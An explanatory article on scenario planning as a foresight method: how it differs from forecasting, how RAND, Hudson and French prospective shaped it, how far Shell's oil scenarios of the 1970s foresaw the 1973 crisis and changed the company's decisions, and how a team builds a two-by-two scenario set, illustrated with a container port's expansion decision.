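# Scenario planning as a tool for long-term thinking: methods, practitioners and limits

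## What is scenario planning, and how does it differ from forecasting?

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for an uncertain future. A planning team writes a small set of contrasting accounts of how the world may develop and considers how a decision would turn out in each. Companies, governments and armed forces use it, mostly for decisions whose consequences last years or decades. It is one of a wider family of structured methods for thinking about the future, known as foresight.

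A scenario is an account of one plausible way the future may unfold. Planners write scenarios in sets and do not offer them as predictions. A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how probable it is, and anyone can score its accuracy once the outcome is known. Planners insist on this distinction, but in practice scenarios and forecasts are harder to keep apart than the definitions suggest.

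### One decision, treated twice

Suppose a couple rent a flat in a city and are thinking of buying a house in a town an hour away by train. The mortgage would be £500 a month less than their rent. One of them has to be at her desk in the city two days a week, so she would make about nine return trips a month at £30 each.

To decide by forecasting, they estimate how likely her employer's rule is to last. Suppose they give it a 70 per cent chance of staying at two days a week for the next five years, and a 30 per cent chance of returning to five days, or about 22 trips a month. The move saves them £230 a month at two days and costs them £160 a month at five. The expected saving is 0.7 × 230 − 0.3 × 160, or £113 a month, so they buy. Five years later they can check what the employer did, and if they record many such forecasts, they can see whether events they called 70 per cent likely happened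 about seven times in ten.

In scenario planning, they begin by listing the driving forces, the factors outside their control that will shape their future: the attendance rule, the train timetable, interest rates, and the health of a parent who lives in the city. Some developments are nearly certain and go into every scenario. Their daughter, for example, will start school in two years whatever happens. They then look for critical uncertainties, the driving forces that matter greatly to the decision but whose direction nobody knows, and choose the attendance rule and the direct train. Finally, they write three short accounts of the future. In the first, the employer gives up half its offices and reduces the required office days from two to one. In the second, a new chief executive calls everybody back to the office. In the third, the attendance rule stays the same, but the railway company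 withdraws the direct service and each office day requires four hours of travel.

These three accounts are their scenario set. The couple ask how they would live in each, rather than which is most likely. They find that the house would serve them badly in two of the three, while renting in the town for a year would be tolerable in all of them. They also notice that they left the railway out of their first calculation, though a careful forecaster could have included it. If the two-day rule and the train both survive, they will have spent a year's rent unnecessarily.

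If the couple have good grounds for their 70 per cent, such as the record of similar employers, discarding it would be wasteful. The case for scenarios is stronger under deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. If she gives the two-day rule a 70 per cent chance and he gives it 30, the same calculation with his figure produces a loss of £43 a month. With no record to check either estimate against, the result depends on whose estimate they use.

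*Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) makes a related point with the example of a driver approaching a yellow traffic light. Whether she brakes or speeds up depends on her temperament, the time of day and how she judges the junction, so an observer can say with confidence only that different outcomes are possible. The example is weaker than it looks, because lights turn yellow thousands of times a day and a traffic engineer who counts cars can forecast quite well what share of drivers will brake. Planners have no comparable record of past cases for an employer's next policy, or for most of the decisions they bring to scenarios.

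### Where the line with forecasting runs

Unlike a scenario writer, a forecaster makes a claim that can be scored against what happens. That claim can cover more than one future, as when a weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. *The Use of Scenario Analysis in Disclosure of Climate-Related Risks and Opportunities* (2017), from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, a body that advised companies on reporting climate risk, comes close to basing the difference on the number of futures. It says that forecasting often means predicting a single, most probable trend. The same guidance separates scenarios from sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes an assumption and recalculates to see how much one variable matters. Financial analysts often call each recalculation a scenario, which is one reason the word has become so loose.

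Scenarios also contain forecasts. Pierre Wack, who developed the method at the oil company Shell, called these "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example, which Farber and Lakhtakia quote, is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows of it can say that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days after that, and at Benares two days later still. Planners include such elements in every scenario, so if one of them turns out wrong, every scenario is wrong, however much the scenarios differ in other ways.

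Scholars have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is, but Spaniol and Rowland (2018) concluded in *Defining scenario* that there is much less confusion than scholars believe. They searched a library of the literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, and counted the words in the 77 that were definitions. The most common terms fell into six groups: the future, the world outside the organisation, possibility and plausibility, narrative, membership of a set of scenarios, and difference from the others in the set.

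That is probably right about vocabulary, but their library came mainly from one school of practice, and people can use the same words while doing different things. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, found that some writers use "scenario" to mean a snapshot of the world at a future date, while others mean the chain of events that leads there. He also doubts surveys of how many firms use scenarios, because respondents may mean different things by the word.

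### What makes a good scenario

Practitioners apply four criteria to each scenario and a fifth to the set, though the wording varies. TCFD took its version from a 2001 World Bank guide, and *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) restates much the same list for use in software.

A scenario should be plausible, meaning that the events could happen and the account of how they happen is believable. It does not have to be likely. People can judge plausibility only by what they know now, so they tend to find a future with no precedent implausible until it happens. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two of the method's founders, wrote in 1967 that most sequences of events seem plausible only because they happened, and that "a man who knew no history might not believe any".

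A scenario should be internally consistent. In the couple's second story, an employer that calls everybody back to the office cannot also be selling the building. Bradfield cites Paul Schoemaker's three checks: the trends must be compatible within the scenario's time frame, the outcomes of the different uncertainties must fit together, and no actor should end up in a position it would never tolerate. Applying this criterion too strictly produces tame scenarios, though, because breaks with the past are the hardest things to fit into a consistent story.

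A scenario should be relevant to the decision it is meant to inform, so its relevance depends on who will use it. A doomsday scenario that leaves the reader no choices is of no use to a decision-maker, however well argued it is. A scenario should also be challenging, in that it contradicts something the organisation takes for granted. But the more it upsets its readers' expectations, the less plausible they will find it.

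The scenarios in a set should differ in structure, not merely in degree. High, medium and low growth, for example, count as one scenario because only the growth rate changes.

Nobody has turned these criteria into a measure. Each requires judgment, and Bradfield found no research on how to trade one off against another. He also relays an observation that people have made good decisions using scenarios that failed the basic criteria, and bad decisions using scenarios that met them. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, still report a lack of standard objective criteria for quality.

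### Origins and schools

The American line of scenario planning began with decisions about weapons. After the Second World War, the US Department of Defense had to choose which systems to fund years before anyone could know how well they would work, what rival powers would build, or what the political situation would be. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research group that grew out of a US Air Force project, responded with an approach they called systems analysis. Farber and Lakhtakia trace scenario planning to the limits of the earlier practice at RAND of assigning probabilities to outcomes and looking for the best expected result.

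Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, thought that military planning rested on wishful thinking, and in the 1950s he wrote accounts of how an accidental nuclear war might come about. The public learned of this work only in 1960, from his book *On Thermonuclear War*. The word "scenario" came from Hollywood. By one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked its emphasis on telling a story rather than forecasting.

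Kahn left in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, where he applied the method to society at large. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Wiener defined scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" that direct attention to causes and points of decision. A scenario in this sense describes how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. Many later definitions unfortunately omit the actors' options, which tie the story to a choice.

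After conventional forecasts had repeatedly failed in France, the philosopher Gaston Berger founded the Centre d'Études Prospectives in the 1950s and named his approach *la prospective*. Berger held that people could create the future, and his centre wrote scenarios of desirable futures to guide public policy. Pierre Massé, who directed national economic planning, brought the approach into the French plan for 1960–65.

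Companies followed around 1970, when Shell and General Electric began experimenting with scenarios. In 1971, General Electric produced four scenarios of economic and social conditions in 1980. Bradfield cites surveys by Robert Linneman and Harold Klein in which the number of American firms using the method doubled in the two years after the 1973 oil crisis. They estimated that almost half of the thousand largest American industrial firms were using it by the early 1980s.

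Bradfield sorts the methods that came out of this history into three schools:

- Intuitive logics, the school associated with Shell, builds scenarios by group discussion and causal reasoning without formal calculation.
- French *prospective* keeps Berger's interest in futures that people might choose, to which Michel Godet later added computer programs for analysing variables, actors and probabilities.
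- The probability-based American methods, or "probabilistic modified trends", project past data forward and then adjust the line using experts' estimates of how likely various unprecedented events are and what each would do to it.

Spaniol and Rowland match the three schools, in the same order, to plausible, preferred and probable futures. The claim that scenarios are not predictions therefore fits the first school best and the last one poorly. Doganova, in *The scenario method*, lists predictive scenarios as a separate category from exploratory and normative ones. Whether a scenario should have a probability at all is still disputed. Intuitive logics has nonetheless become the default. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, regretted that most practitioners did not know the Shell technique was only one of more than two dozen.

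### What planners claim for it, and what would count as evidence

When critics said scenarios were divorced from reality, Kahn replied that this was a fault of particular scenarios, not of the method, and that even an unrealistic scenario could help a discussion. His reply is fair, but it makes the method very hard to fault. Judging whether scenarios work requires first stating what they should achieve. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, name three common objectives: understanding the causes behind events, challenging conventional thinking, and improving decisions. Others add early warning and better relations between the participants. For weighing the evidence, these objectives can be reduced to four claims.

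The boldest claim made for scenarios is that they help people anticipate events. To test it, researchers need to compare the scenarios, as originally written, with what then happened, and count the misses as well as the hits. Wack himself proposed asking which significant events the scenarios had left out. Even a hit may mean little, because four very different futures will usually include something that resembles the outcome. Researchers therefore need to compare the scenarios with what ordinary forecasters expected at the same date. Some planners reject this test and say that accuracy is irrelevant to an aid to thinking. That position is consistent, but planners who hold it should not advertise the scenarios that came true.

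Scenarios that never come true could still challenge managers' assumptions. To test this, researchers could record what managers expect, how sure they are and which possibilities they have considered, both before and after the exercise. Comparing them with similar managers who spent the time on something else would show how much of the change came from the scenarios. Bradfield found many testimonials to this benefit but few empirical studies. Even when scenarios change managers' beliefs, the new beliefs may not be more accurate, since a vivid story can also mislead people.

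Planners also use scenarios to test strategies. TCFD's *Guidance on Scenario Analysis for Non-Financial Companies* (2020) includes in this testing contingency plans and the "trigger points" that set them in motion. The first evidence to look for is a written record showing that an organisation added or dropped an option because of a scenario. This is close to Wack's other question, whether the scenarios led to action. Whether the resulting choices were better is much harder to establish, because only one future happens. The couple who rent for a year will look foolish if nothing changes, but they may still have chosen well. Researchers would need to study many decisions, or use a simulated environment they can run repeatedly, to tell whether such caution is prudent or wasteful.

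The last claim is that scenarios help people agree. Farber and Lakhtakia hope that scenarios will give engineers and social scientists a common language, and Chermack and colleagues cite research in which trust between participants rose. To test the claim, researchers could compare people who used scenarios with people who met for just as long without them, and see whether those who disagreed beforehand understood one another better and later acted together. Such a result would not show that their shared picture was accurate. Agreement can also work against the second claim, because a group can agree quickly by leaving out the scenario its members find most uncomfortable.

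## Did Shell's scenarios foresee the 1973 oil crisis, and did they change what Shell did?

In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, Arab oil producers cut supplies in response to Western support for Israel, and the price of oil soon quadrupled. Records from before the embargo show that Shell's planners foresaw that power over oil prices would pass to the producing countries, but not the embargo itself or how far the price would rise. There is also little evidence that scenarios put Shell ahead of its rivals. Yet much of the reputation of scenario planning rests on the story that Shell's planners saw the crisis coming, its managers prepared for it, and the company pulled ahead as a result.

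### From one forecast to several futures

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system that planned the whole business from the oil well to the petrol station. It looked six years ahead, with only the first year in detail. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios*, published after he retired, that managers had unconsciously designed the system for a world of "more of the same". Six years was also too short for a company whose projects took so long to build. Shell's planners looked further ahead, first to the year 2000 and then, with about a dozen of the group's companies and divisions, over fifteen years. They concluded that oil would change from a buyers' market to a sellers' market, which would mean that the forecasts behind every six-year plan were wrong. Shell tried scenarios alongside the old system in 1971, recommended them to the whole group in 1973,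 and then phased the old system out.

Wack, the person most often associated with this work, joined it late. For *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the operation. Their account begins with Jimmy Davidson, who ran planning for Shell's exploration and production division and in 1965 asked Ted Newland, a long-serving Shell man, to start long-term studies. Newland got "a little cubicle on the 18th floor" and almost no instructions. He wrote a study of the year 2000, drawing on Herman Kahn's methods, and then worked out alternative futures with his colleague Henk Alkema. Their first oil-price scenarios reached senior executives by mid-1971. Around that time Davidson, by then head of planning for the whole group, brought Wack over from Shell's French company to get the executives to listen.

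Wack had already tried scenarios in France. He combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open an oil market that favoured French companies, to produce four scenarios. Each suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted and the exercise gave managers no way to choose between them. He decided that planners had to study how the uncertainties affected one another, because some combinations might be impossible. Wilkinson and Kupers say this kind of two-by-two matrix was never central at Shell, though many people now think of it as Shell's method.

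### Why Wack thought cheap oil could not last

Wack began with demand for oil. American oil production had peaked, and American gas production levelled off in 1972. Energy companies were leaving coal undeveloped because they expected nuclear power to replace it, yet too few nuclear plants were running. Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20 per cent a year. The industry would soon have almost no spare capacity, so most of the extra oil would have to come from the Middle East.

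Wack then asked whether each producing country would want to supply it. He compared each country's reserves with what he called its absorptive capacity, meaning how much oil revenue it could spend productively. He found no country with plenty of both. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in a bank. Indonesia had a large population and an enormous need for money, but lacked the reserves. Within about five years, Iran would be pumping more oil than it discovered, and would then gain more by raising prices than by raising output. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack wrote. Saudi Arabia and Iran could each have reason to limit output without being hostile to the West.

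Wack therefore treated the tight market and the producers' growing power as predetermined. He left open when the break would come, how high prices would go, and how the consuming countries would respond. In September 1972 the planners showed top management six scenarios built on this division, grouped into two families. In the A family, supply broke down in 1975, when the oil companies' Tehran price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The three A scenarios differed in who dealt with the shortage: private companies, governments or nobody.

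In the B family, enough energy somehow became available, as most of Shell's managers assumed it would. The planners included it mainly to show what that assumption required. They called one version "three miracles":

- Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province. Shell's own exploration staff gave each province a 30 per cent chance.
- The producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted and bank the surplus, where inflation would eat into it. Saudi Arabia alone would have to supply 24 million barrels a day.
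- With no spare capacity left, nothing could go wrong. There could be no war in the region, no serious accident and no unexpected peak in demand.

If there were only three provinces and their chances were independent, the first miracle alone would have a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3 per cent. If success in one province made success in the others more likely, the probability would be higher, but never more than 30 per cent. The argument is strong because cheap oil required all three miracles, so the failure of any one was enough for a disruption. It is also a forecast, because Wack was telling managers that one family of futures would almost certainly not happen.

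### Why the first scenarios failed with managers

The planners' 1971 set contained four scenarios. In the first, existing trends continued. In the second, producing governments tripled their tax on oil. In the third, economic growth halved, and in the fourth, demand moved towards coal and nuclear power. Each scenario was internally consistent and together they covered a wide range, so they would have passed most tests of a good scenario. But by Wack's account, top managers could see nothing to do in response.

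He rejected the idea that this came from a dislike of uncertainty. The same people regularly risked $5 million or $50 million on wells that might be dry, but they had geological theory and records of similar rock formations to guide them. The 1971 scenarios presented uncertainties without giving managers anything to exercise their judgment on. The study of each country's interests was meant to fill that gap.

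The 1972 scenarios only partly changed what Shell did. They impressed top management, which decided to extend scenario planning and to warn the governments of the main consuming countries. But over the following months, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack concluded that managers choose among the options they can see within their own picture of the world, and that a scenario that does not change that picture has as much effect as "water on a stone". From then on he aimed to change how managers saw the world, and cared less about producing a good document.

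In 1973, he says, the planners put the price shock into every main scenario and explained what it meant for each part of the company. They told exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions, and refining and marketing managers that their industry would soon be a low-growth one. For those who still expected expansion, the planners added two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came five years late, roughly the time needed to build a plant, or fifteen years late, roughly the time needed to pay it off. Managers could use them to calculate their regret if they prepared too early.

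Wack also came to think that he had shown managers too much at once. His second article, *Shooting the Rapids*, opens with six scenarios by a futurist, which Wack found beautifully written but "impenetrable". His own 1972 set also had six scenarios, none with a memorable name.

*'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a history based on Wack's papers and British government archives, describes how Wack and Newland tried to make senior executives receptive. They took them to a monastery at Lurs, in France, and deliberately frustrated them for four or five days. Turnbull compares this to the methods of a cult. The comparison may be harsh, but a technique for changing managers' beliefs will work just as well when the planners are wrong.

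### What the planners had written before the embargo

Jefferson (2022) went back to the original documents in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. He became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, just after the crisis began. In the table below, the prices and the two 1973 documents come from Jefferson, the warning to the prime minister comes from Turnbull, and the 1972 presentation comes from Wack.

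| Date | Document or occasion | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Study of producing governments' share of oil revenue | No price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985 |
| October 1971 | Warning to Edward Heath, the British prime minister | A major energy crisis in 10 to 25 years |
| September 1972 | A-family scenarios | A break in supply in 1975 |
| January 1973 | Scenario book for that year's planning | Up to $6.15 a barrel in the "Energy Crisis" scenario; sudden changes in price and supply before 1980 in all three A scenarios |
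| May 1973 | Paper on oil and the world economy | One crisis scenario, which its authors called "an extreme assumption" |

The scenarios had the direction right throughout, and the expected date moved steadily closer. But they underestimated the price, which reached $13 by 1975, more than twice the figure in the worst scenario. In *The man who saw the future*, an admiring profile of Wack in strategy+business, Art Kleiner writes that the planners warned during 1972 and early 1973 that oil could reach $10. That warning is not in the January 1973 book, though somebody may well have given it. Jefferson himself had given Shell's chairman a guess of $10 to $12 before he joined the company.

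No one at Shell predicted an embargo over a war. The planners expected the break in 1975 because a contract was due for renegotiation that year. Wack's model of the oil market did include "accidents", some of them political, which he compared to typhoons in the Philippines because they were sure to happen but no one knew when. Including them was sensible, but a coup or an explosion would have fitted the category as well as an embargo did.

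It is also unclear when the planners became as certain as Wack later said. He wrote that by the time of the 1973 scenarios, which he called "the Rapids", they knew that a price shock would happen. Jefferson traces the name to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, two of them Shell economists, also date the Rapids to 1974 in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005). In May 1973 the planners called the shock an extreme assumption, which they would hardly have done if they already regarded it as certain. Wack was writing twelve years later, and hindsight may have led him to remember more certainty than there was.

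Shell's planners did better than Britain's Treasury and Department of Trade and Industry, which were expecting oil prices to fall, but they do not stand out from the rest of the industry. Turnbull found that BP gave the British government a similar warning and that other companies were also warning of shortages.

The next oil shock, which followed the Iranian revolution of 1979, is a second test of Shell's scenarios. Kleiner lists it among the events that scenarios warned Shell's directors about in advance. Jefferson says that he had a hunch in March 1976 that the Shah would fall, that only one colleague on the scenario team supported him, and that the planners' book of June 1978 only mentioned a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. He calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists" who missed the growing danger. Jefferson has his own reputation to protect, and he admits that it was only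 a hunch. But if he is even roughly right, the method did not reliably produce foresight even when the same two men used it.

### What Shell did differently

The most specific story comes from refining. *Case study* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) describes how Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refineries, reasoned that if crude oil became expensive, motorists would keep buying petrol because they had no substitute, while customers who burned heavy fuel oil for heat could switch to coal or gas. He proposed building more cracking plant, which turns heavy products into light ones, and leaving the heavy-fuel customers to competitors. The plant was extremely expensive but became very profitable when oil prices rose. Choufoer already had the idea, but the scenarios strengthened his case and may have decided whether Shell spent the money. The account comes from a book by Kees van der Heijden,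 who later ran Shell's scenario team.

There is more direct testimony that the planners influenced Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. They had argued in January 1971 that higher oil prices would make both attractive, and Davidson later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in the investments. In 1973, for example, Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new gas-cooled reactor design. Shell eventually concluded that the reactor could not be built at a profit, and Gulf bought back the stake in 1981. So one of the best-documented effects of the scenarios was an expensive mistake. Turnbull considers Shell's diversification partly successful because it paid for exploration work that helped find the Brent oil field in the North Sea in 1971. But he dates the policy from 1967, which would make it a result of Newland's early warnings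 rather than anything Wack showed managers.

Shell (2013) claims gains "running into the billions of dollars" from refineries and other installations that it sold or chose not to replace. Calculating that figure requires estimating what Shell would have done without scenarios, when every oil company was facing the same fall in demand. Jefferson supports the general idea and recalls that the scenario team mostly talked managers out of investing too heavily. In 1975 he persuaded the chemicals planners that a promising rise in orders was only customers restocking, and in 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to argue against expanding refineries in Europe.

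Historians disagree about how much the scenarios influenced Shell. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that scenarios gained their standing in business through the personal authority of "thought leaders" such as Wack. Turnbull reports that Fosbrook doubts they affected Shell's operations at all, and replies that Wack's papers show they did. The two views are compatible if the scenarios had some influence and later accounts exaggerated it.

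The evidence that Shell came out ahead is weaker still. Kleiner notes that *Forbes* called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the big oil companies in the late 1960s, and that it then became one of the industry's two leaders. The other was Exxon, so there was evidently more than one way to reach that position. Kleiner also writes that everybody in the industry knew the old order was ending and nobody was prepared to act. On that view, Shell's advantage lay in acting on what others also knew, but two thirds of its own decision centres had not acted either. Wilkinson and Kupers report that their interviews produced "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. Their admission carries weight because Wilkinson spent nearly a decade on the scenario team and both think highly of the method.

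Shell's planners came to describe the benefit of scenario planning as learning. Arie de Geus, a senior figure in the planning department, published an article titled "Planning as Learning" in 1988. The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* reports his interest in companies between 200 and 700 years old, which he believed had usually noticed signs of change and acted before a crisis. A group of survivors cannot show that acting early helped them last, because companies that noticed the same signs, acted on them and failed anyway would not be in the sample.

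### Andersson's rival reading

The historian Jenny Andersson, who also worked from Wack's papers, argues in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) that the scenarios' main role was to project a future in which oil companies still had a place. Shell's own people assume in their accounts that the scenarios existed to improve the company's decisions. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, was calling oil a limited resource to justify higher prices. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and business people, published *The Limits to Growth*, which questioned whether economic growth could continue. Both arguments gave governments reasons to regulate or nationalise the industry. Andersson says scenarios let Shell answer with stories in which innovation and open markets overcame the limits. She finds that they repeatedly contrasted a harmonious world of free trade with a chaotic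 one run by governments. If she is right, the scenarios were less neutral than planners claimed.

Shell certainly used scenarios outside the company, and its planners took the early ones to British and American officials. In a 1979 paper on large industrial projects, they discussed involving local people early as a way to overcome resistance. Turnbull, drawing on government files, reports that Victor Rothschild, the head of Heath's policy unit, had until recently been Shell's director of research, and that several of the staff also came from the company. In May 1973 the unit produced its own energy report with easy, scarce and crisis cases, the last with oil at $9 a barrel. Shell's planners were meanwhile recommending that consuming countries waste less oil. Turnbull interprets this advice, odd for an oil company, as an attempt to weaken OPEC and head off nationalisation.

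Andersson's evidence is weaker on what Shell intended at the start. Many of the papers are undated and unsigned. She presents the use of scenarios to "cultivate good relations with governments" as a lesson of the 1967 study, but she cites a 1984 document for the phrase. *The Limits to Growth* and the embargo came too late to explain why Shell began using scenarios, though she traces the first exercise to OPEC's rise, which came earlier.

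Former Shell planners acknowledge the outside uses. Wilkinson and Kupers say that scenarios helped Shell gain access to governments and state oil companies. Jefferson recalls a visit to Washington in 1975 at which officials gathered nearly 250 people within hours to hear the latest set. But writing a year after Andersson, he still describes their main purpose as helping Shell's employees to think about opportunities and threats. He also remembers that the team was divided. Wack and Newland took the harmonious scenario of 1974, "A New Belle Epoque", seriously, while most of their colleagues thought the darker "World of Internal Contradictions" more realistic. This disagreement suggests that the department had no agreed message to sell. Most likely the scenarios served both purposes, since a warning that frightened Shell's managers could also be useful in meetings with ministers.

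### Shell's scenarios since the 1970s

Shell's scenario planning continued after Wack and Newland retired in 1982, although Wilkinson and Kupers count at least three times when it was nearly shut down. Top managers largely ignored it in the 1980s, so van der Heijden, who took over in 1988, began interviewing executives at length about their concerns. From 1989 the team usually wrote two scenarios, because managers given three had tended to pick the middle one, and from 1992 Shell published shortened versions. Cornelius and colleagues credit the scenarios with anticipating the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s and the collapse of the Soviet Union, but concede that they underestimated China's rise and the new scale of global terrorism. In 2007 the team built a large model of the world's energy system. The model did not fit the financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom or Germany's faster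 move to renewables, but the planners had used it to study a deep recession, which helped them give executives credible scenarios within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, judge that the later scenarios were perhaps less farsighted than the first ones but had far more impact, because senior leaders owned them. They add that this ownership was not enough until Shell also trained its staff and redesigned its planning system. In a film on Shell's website, the scholar Philip Bobbitt says that scenario planning is "really about the present" and that the worst temptation is to think it is about the future.

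## How does a team build a set of scenarios and use it to test a decision?

Most teams build scenarios in a workshop that ends in a two-by-two matrix. They choose two critical uncertainties and cross the two extremes of one with the two extremes of the other, which gives four scenarios. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde (2023), in *Borrowing from Keynes’ A Treatise on Probability*, trace this procedure to Global Business Network, a consulting firm founded by former Shell employees, and see it as a response to the 1980s, when managers had less time and strategy departments less money.

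Building scenarios can be fairly quick, and Futuribles' *Scenario Building* lists speed among the method's hallmarks, along with flexibility and diverse groups. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, takes beginners through a similar six-step model in a single day and uses the same steps for full projects (*Six Steps of Foresight*, 2026). Some projects take longer. *White Paper on Business of 6G* (Yrjölä, Ahokangas and Matinmikko-Blue, 2020) describes a group that held workshops over four months to write scenarios for the next generation of mobile networks.

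### Framing the decision and interviewing people

Suppose the board of a container port must decide whether to build a large expansion, add half the new berths now and leave the rest for later, or wait. The planners begin by writing down the decision, who will make it and how far ahead to look. New berths might take five years to build and another fifteen to pay for themselves, so the board looks twenty years ahead.

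Teams often start with a question that is too wide or too narrow. "What is the future of shipping?" is too wide because almost any story answers it, and few of those stories would help with the decision about berths. "How large should the expansion be?" is too narrow because it already rules out waiting. Background papers can also skew the team's thinking. *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases* (Crawford, 2021) reports experiments in which even small changes in the information participants received biased their thinking. If a briefing opens with the chief executive's growth plan, the team may well write four scenarios about growth.

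Next, before the group meets, the planners interview board members, shipping lines, dock workers, regulators and residents to learn what each takes for granted. The usual mistake is to talk only to insiders. If the port interviews its existing customers, it will hear a lot about bigger ships and probably nothing about the goods that could travel by rail instead. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) also note in *Scenarios in Computing Research* that interviewees learn little from one another. Workshops fix that, but they take a lot of time and some participants contribute much more than others.

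The people who will make the decision should be in the workshop. Chermack (2022), in *Using Scenarios*, a handbook for practitioners, warns that nothing changes the tone of the work more than leaders who leave for an emergency and never return, or who send somebody more junior. For managers who cannot spare the days, Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, suggest a Delphi exercise, in which participants send in their views separately, read everybody's views without names, and revise their own over two or more rounds. Anonymity also helps because junior staff may keep quiet about opinions their managers will dislike, a problem the basic procedure ignores.

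### From a long list to two axes

The team now lists driving forces. Participants usually work alone first, so that the first person to speak does not set the list for everybody, and many teams use a checklist of political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal factors. The lists get long. The mobile-network group had 146 forces. The team then groups forces that affect one another and draws arrows from causes to effects. At the port, tariffs, consumer spending, freight costs and the location of factories all affect the volume of trade. Teams often mistakenly include things the organisation decides for itself, such as the depth of the port's own channel, which belong among the options.

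The team ranks the groups by impact and uncertainty and drops those that would hardly affect the berths. Predetermined elements, such as the very large ships that shipping lines have already ordered, go into every scenario, and the critical uncertainties become candidates for the axes.

This step is less reliable than it looks because the instructions rarely define "uncertainty". Derbyshire and his co-authors illustrate this with an invented mining company that supplies metals for electric-car batteries and expects between 20 million and 100 million electric cars to be sold in five years' time. Its managers could be unsure how much car sales affect the company's value, whether sales will stay within that range, or which end of the range sales will be closer to. Derbyshire and his colleagues argue that only the last should count. The effect on the company depends on the other forces in each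 scenario, so the team can judge it only when writing the scenarios. A team that doubts its range can resolve that doubt by widening the range before the ranking starts.

They would measure this uncertainty by how much evidence the team has, an idea they take from the economist John Maynard Keynes. They illustrate it with a woman who bets on tennis. In one match, she knows both players well and considers them evenly matched, so she gives each a 50 per cent chance. In another, she has never heard of either player and also gives each 50 per cent. The probabilities are the same, but she is much more uncertain about the second match. On this view, the axes should be the important factors about which the team has the least evidence.

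That is clearer than asking people to place sticky notes on a chart, but a team can lack evidence because it has not looked for any. If nobody on the team knows much about carbon rules, the port should invite a shipping lawyer before it makes those rules a scenario axis.

Suppose the port does this and still chooses trade volume and carbon rules. It then has to build the matrix, which Serious Insights' *The Scenario Planning Matrix* calls the most intellectually challenging analysis in a project and the hardest to teach. Ramírez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, found that even planners within the same school interpret the matrix in two ways. Some use it as a grid of either-or answers, such as yes and no, while others use it as a frame in which each axis runs from less to more.

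Chermack warns that either-or labels easily lead to a good future, a bad future and the status quo. He recommends describing each end of an axis with three or four phrases, and making the ends different in kind. "High trade" could become a world where distant factories still make most goods and ever larger ships carry them, and "low trade" a world where manufacturers have moved close to their customers. UNDP, the United Nations development agency, also asks for clear and specific extremes, but one of its own axes, for AI adoption, runs from "rapid, equitable" to "slow, uneven". This combines speed and fairness on one axis, which leaves no place for adoption that is rapid but uneven.

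### Writing the stories and checking them

Small groups each take one corner of the matrix and write an account of how the world gets there, with events, dates and people who have reasons for what they do. At the port, the four stories might run like this:

- High trade, strict rules: cheap clean fuel arrives, trade keeps growing, and shipping lines choose ports that can refuel the new ships.
- High trade, lax rules: governments postpone their carbon charges, and the lines send larger oil-burning ships that need deep berths.
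- Low trade, strict rules: carbon charges make distant goods expensive, factories move closer to customers, and the port must pay for cleaner equipment with fewer ships to serve.
- Low trade, lax rules: a tariff war shrinks trade, and governments drop their carbon rules to protect jobs.

*What's next?*, a chapter on running strategy workshops, reports that many participants who managed every earlier stage "suddenly freeze" when they have to imagine circumstances that do not exist yet. They are used to relying on facts. Others write something safe. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) cites the complaint that scenario work that gives everybody an equal say can become "an exercise in regression toward the mean". One remedy, which Wright and colleagues recommend, is to have another group attack each finished story.

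The team then checks each story for contradictions. The port's first story depends on cheap clean fuel, because otherwise strict rules would raise freight costs and trade would be unlikely to keep growing. If nobody can explain where the fuel would come from, the team has to rewrite the story or abandon it. Teams usually check their stories by discussion, though formal methods exist for checking every pair of outcomes. In discussion, a team tends to miss contradictions in a story that everybody in the room believes, because people usually find them when somebody disputes the story.

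### Wind-tunnelling and regret

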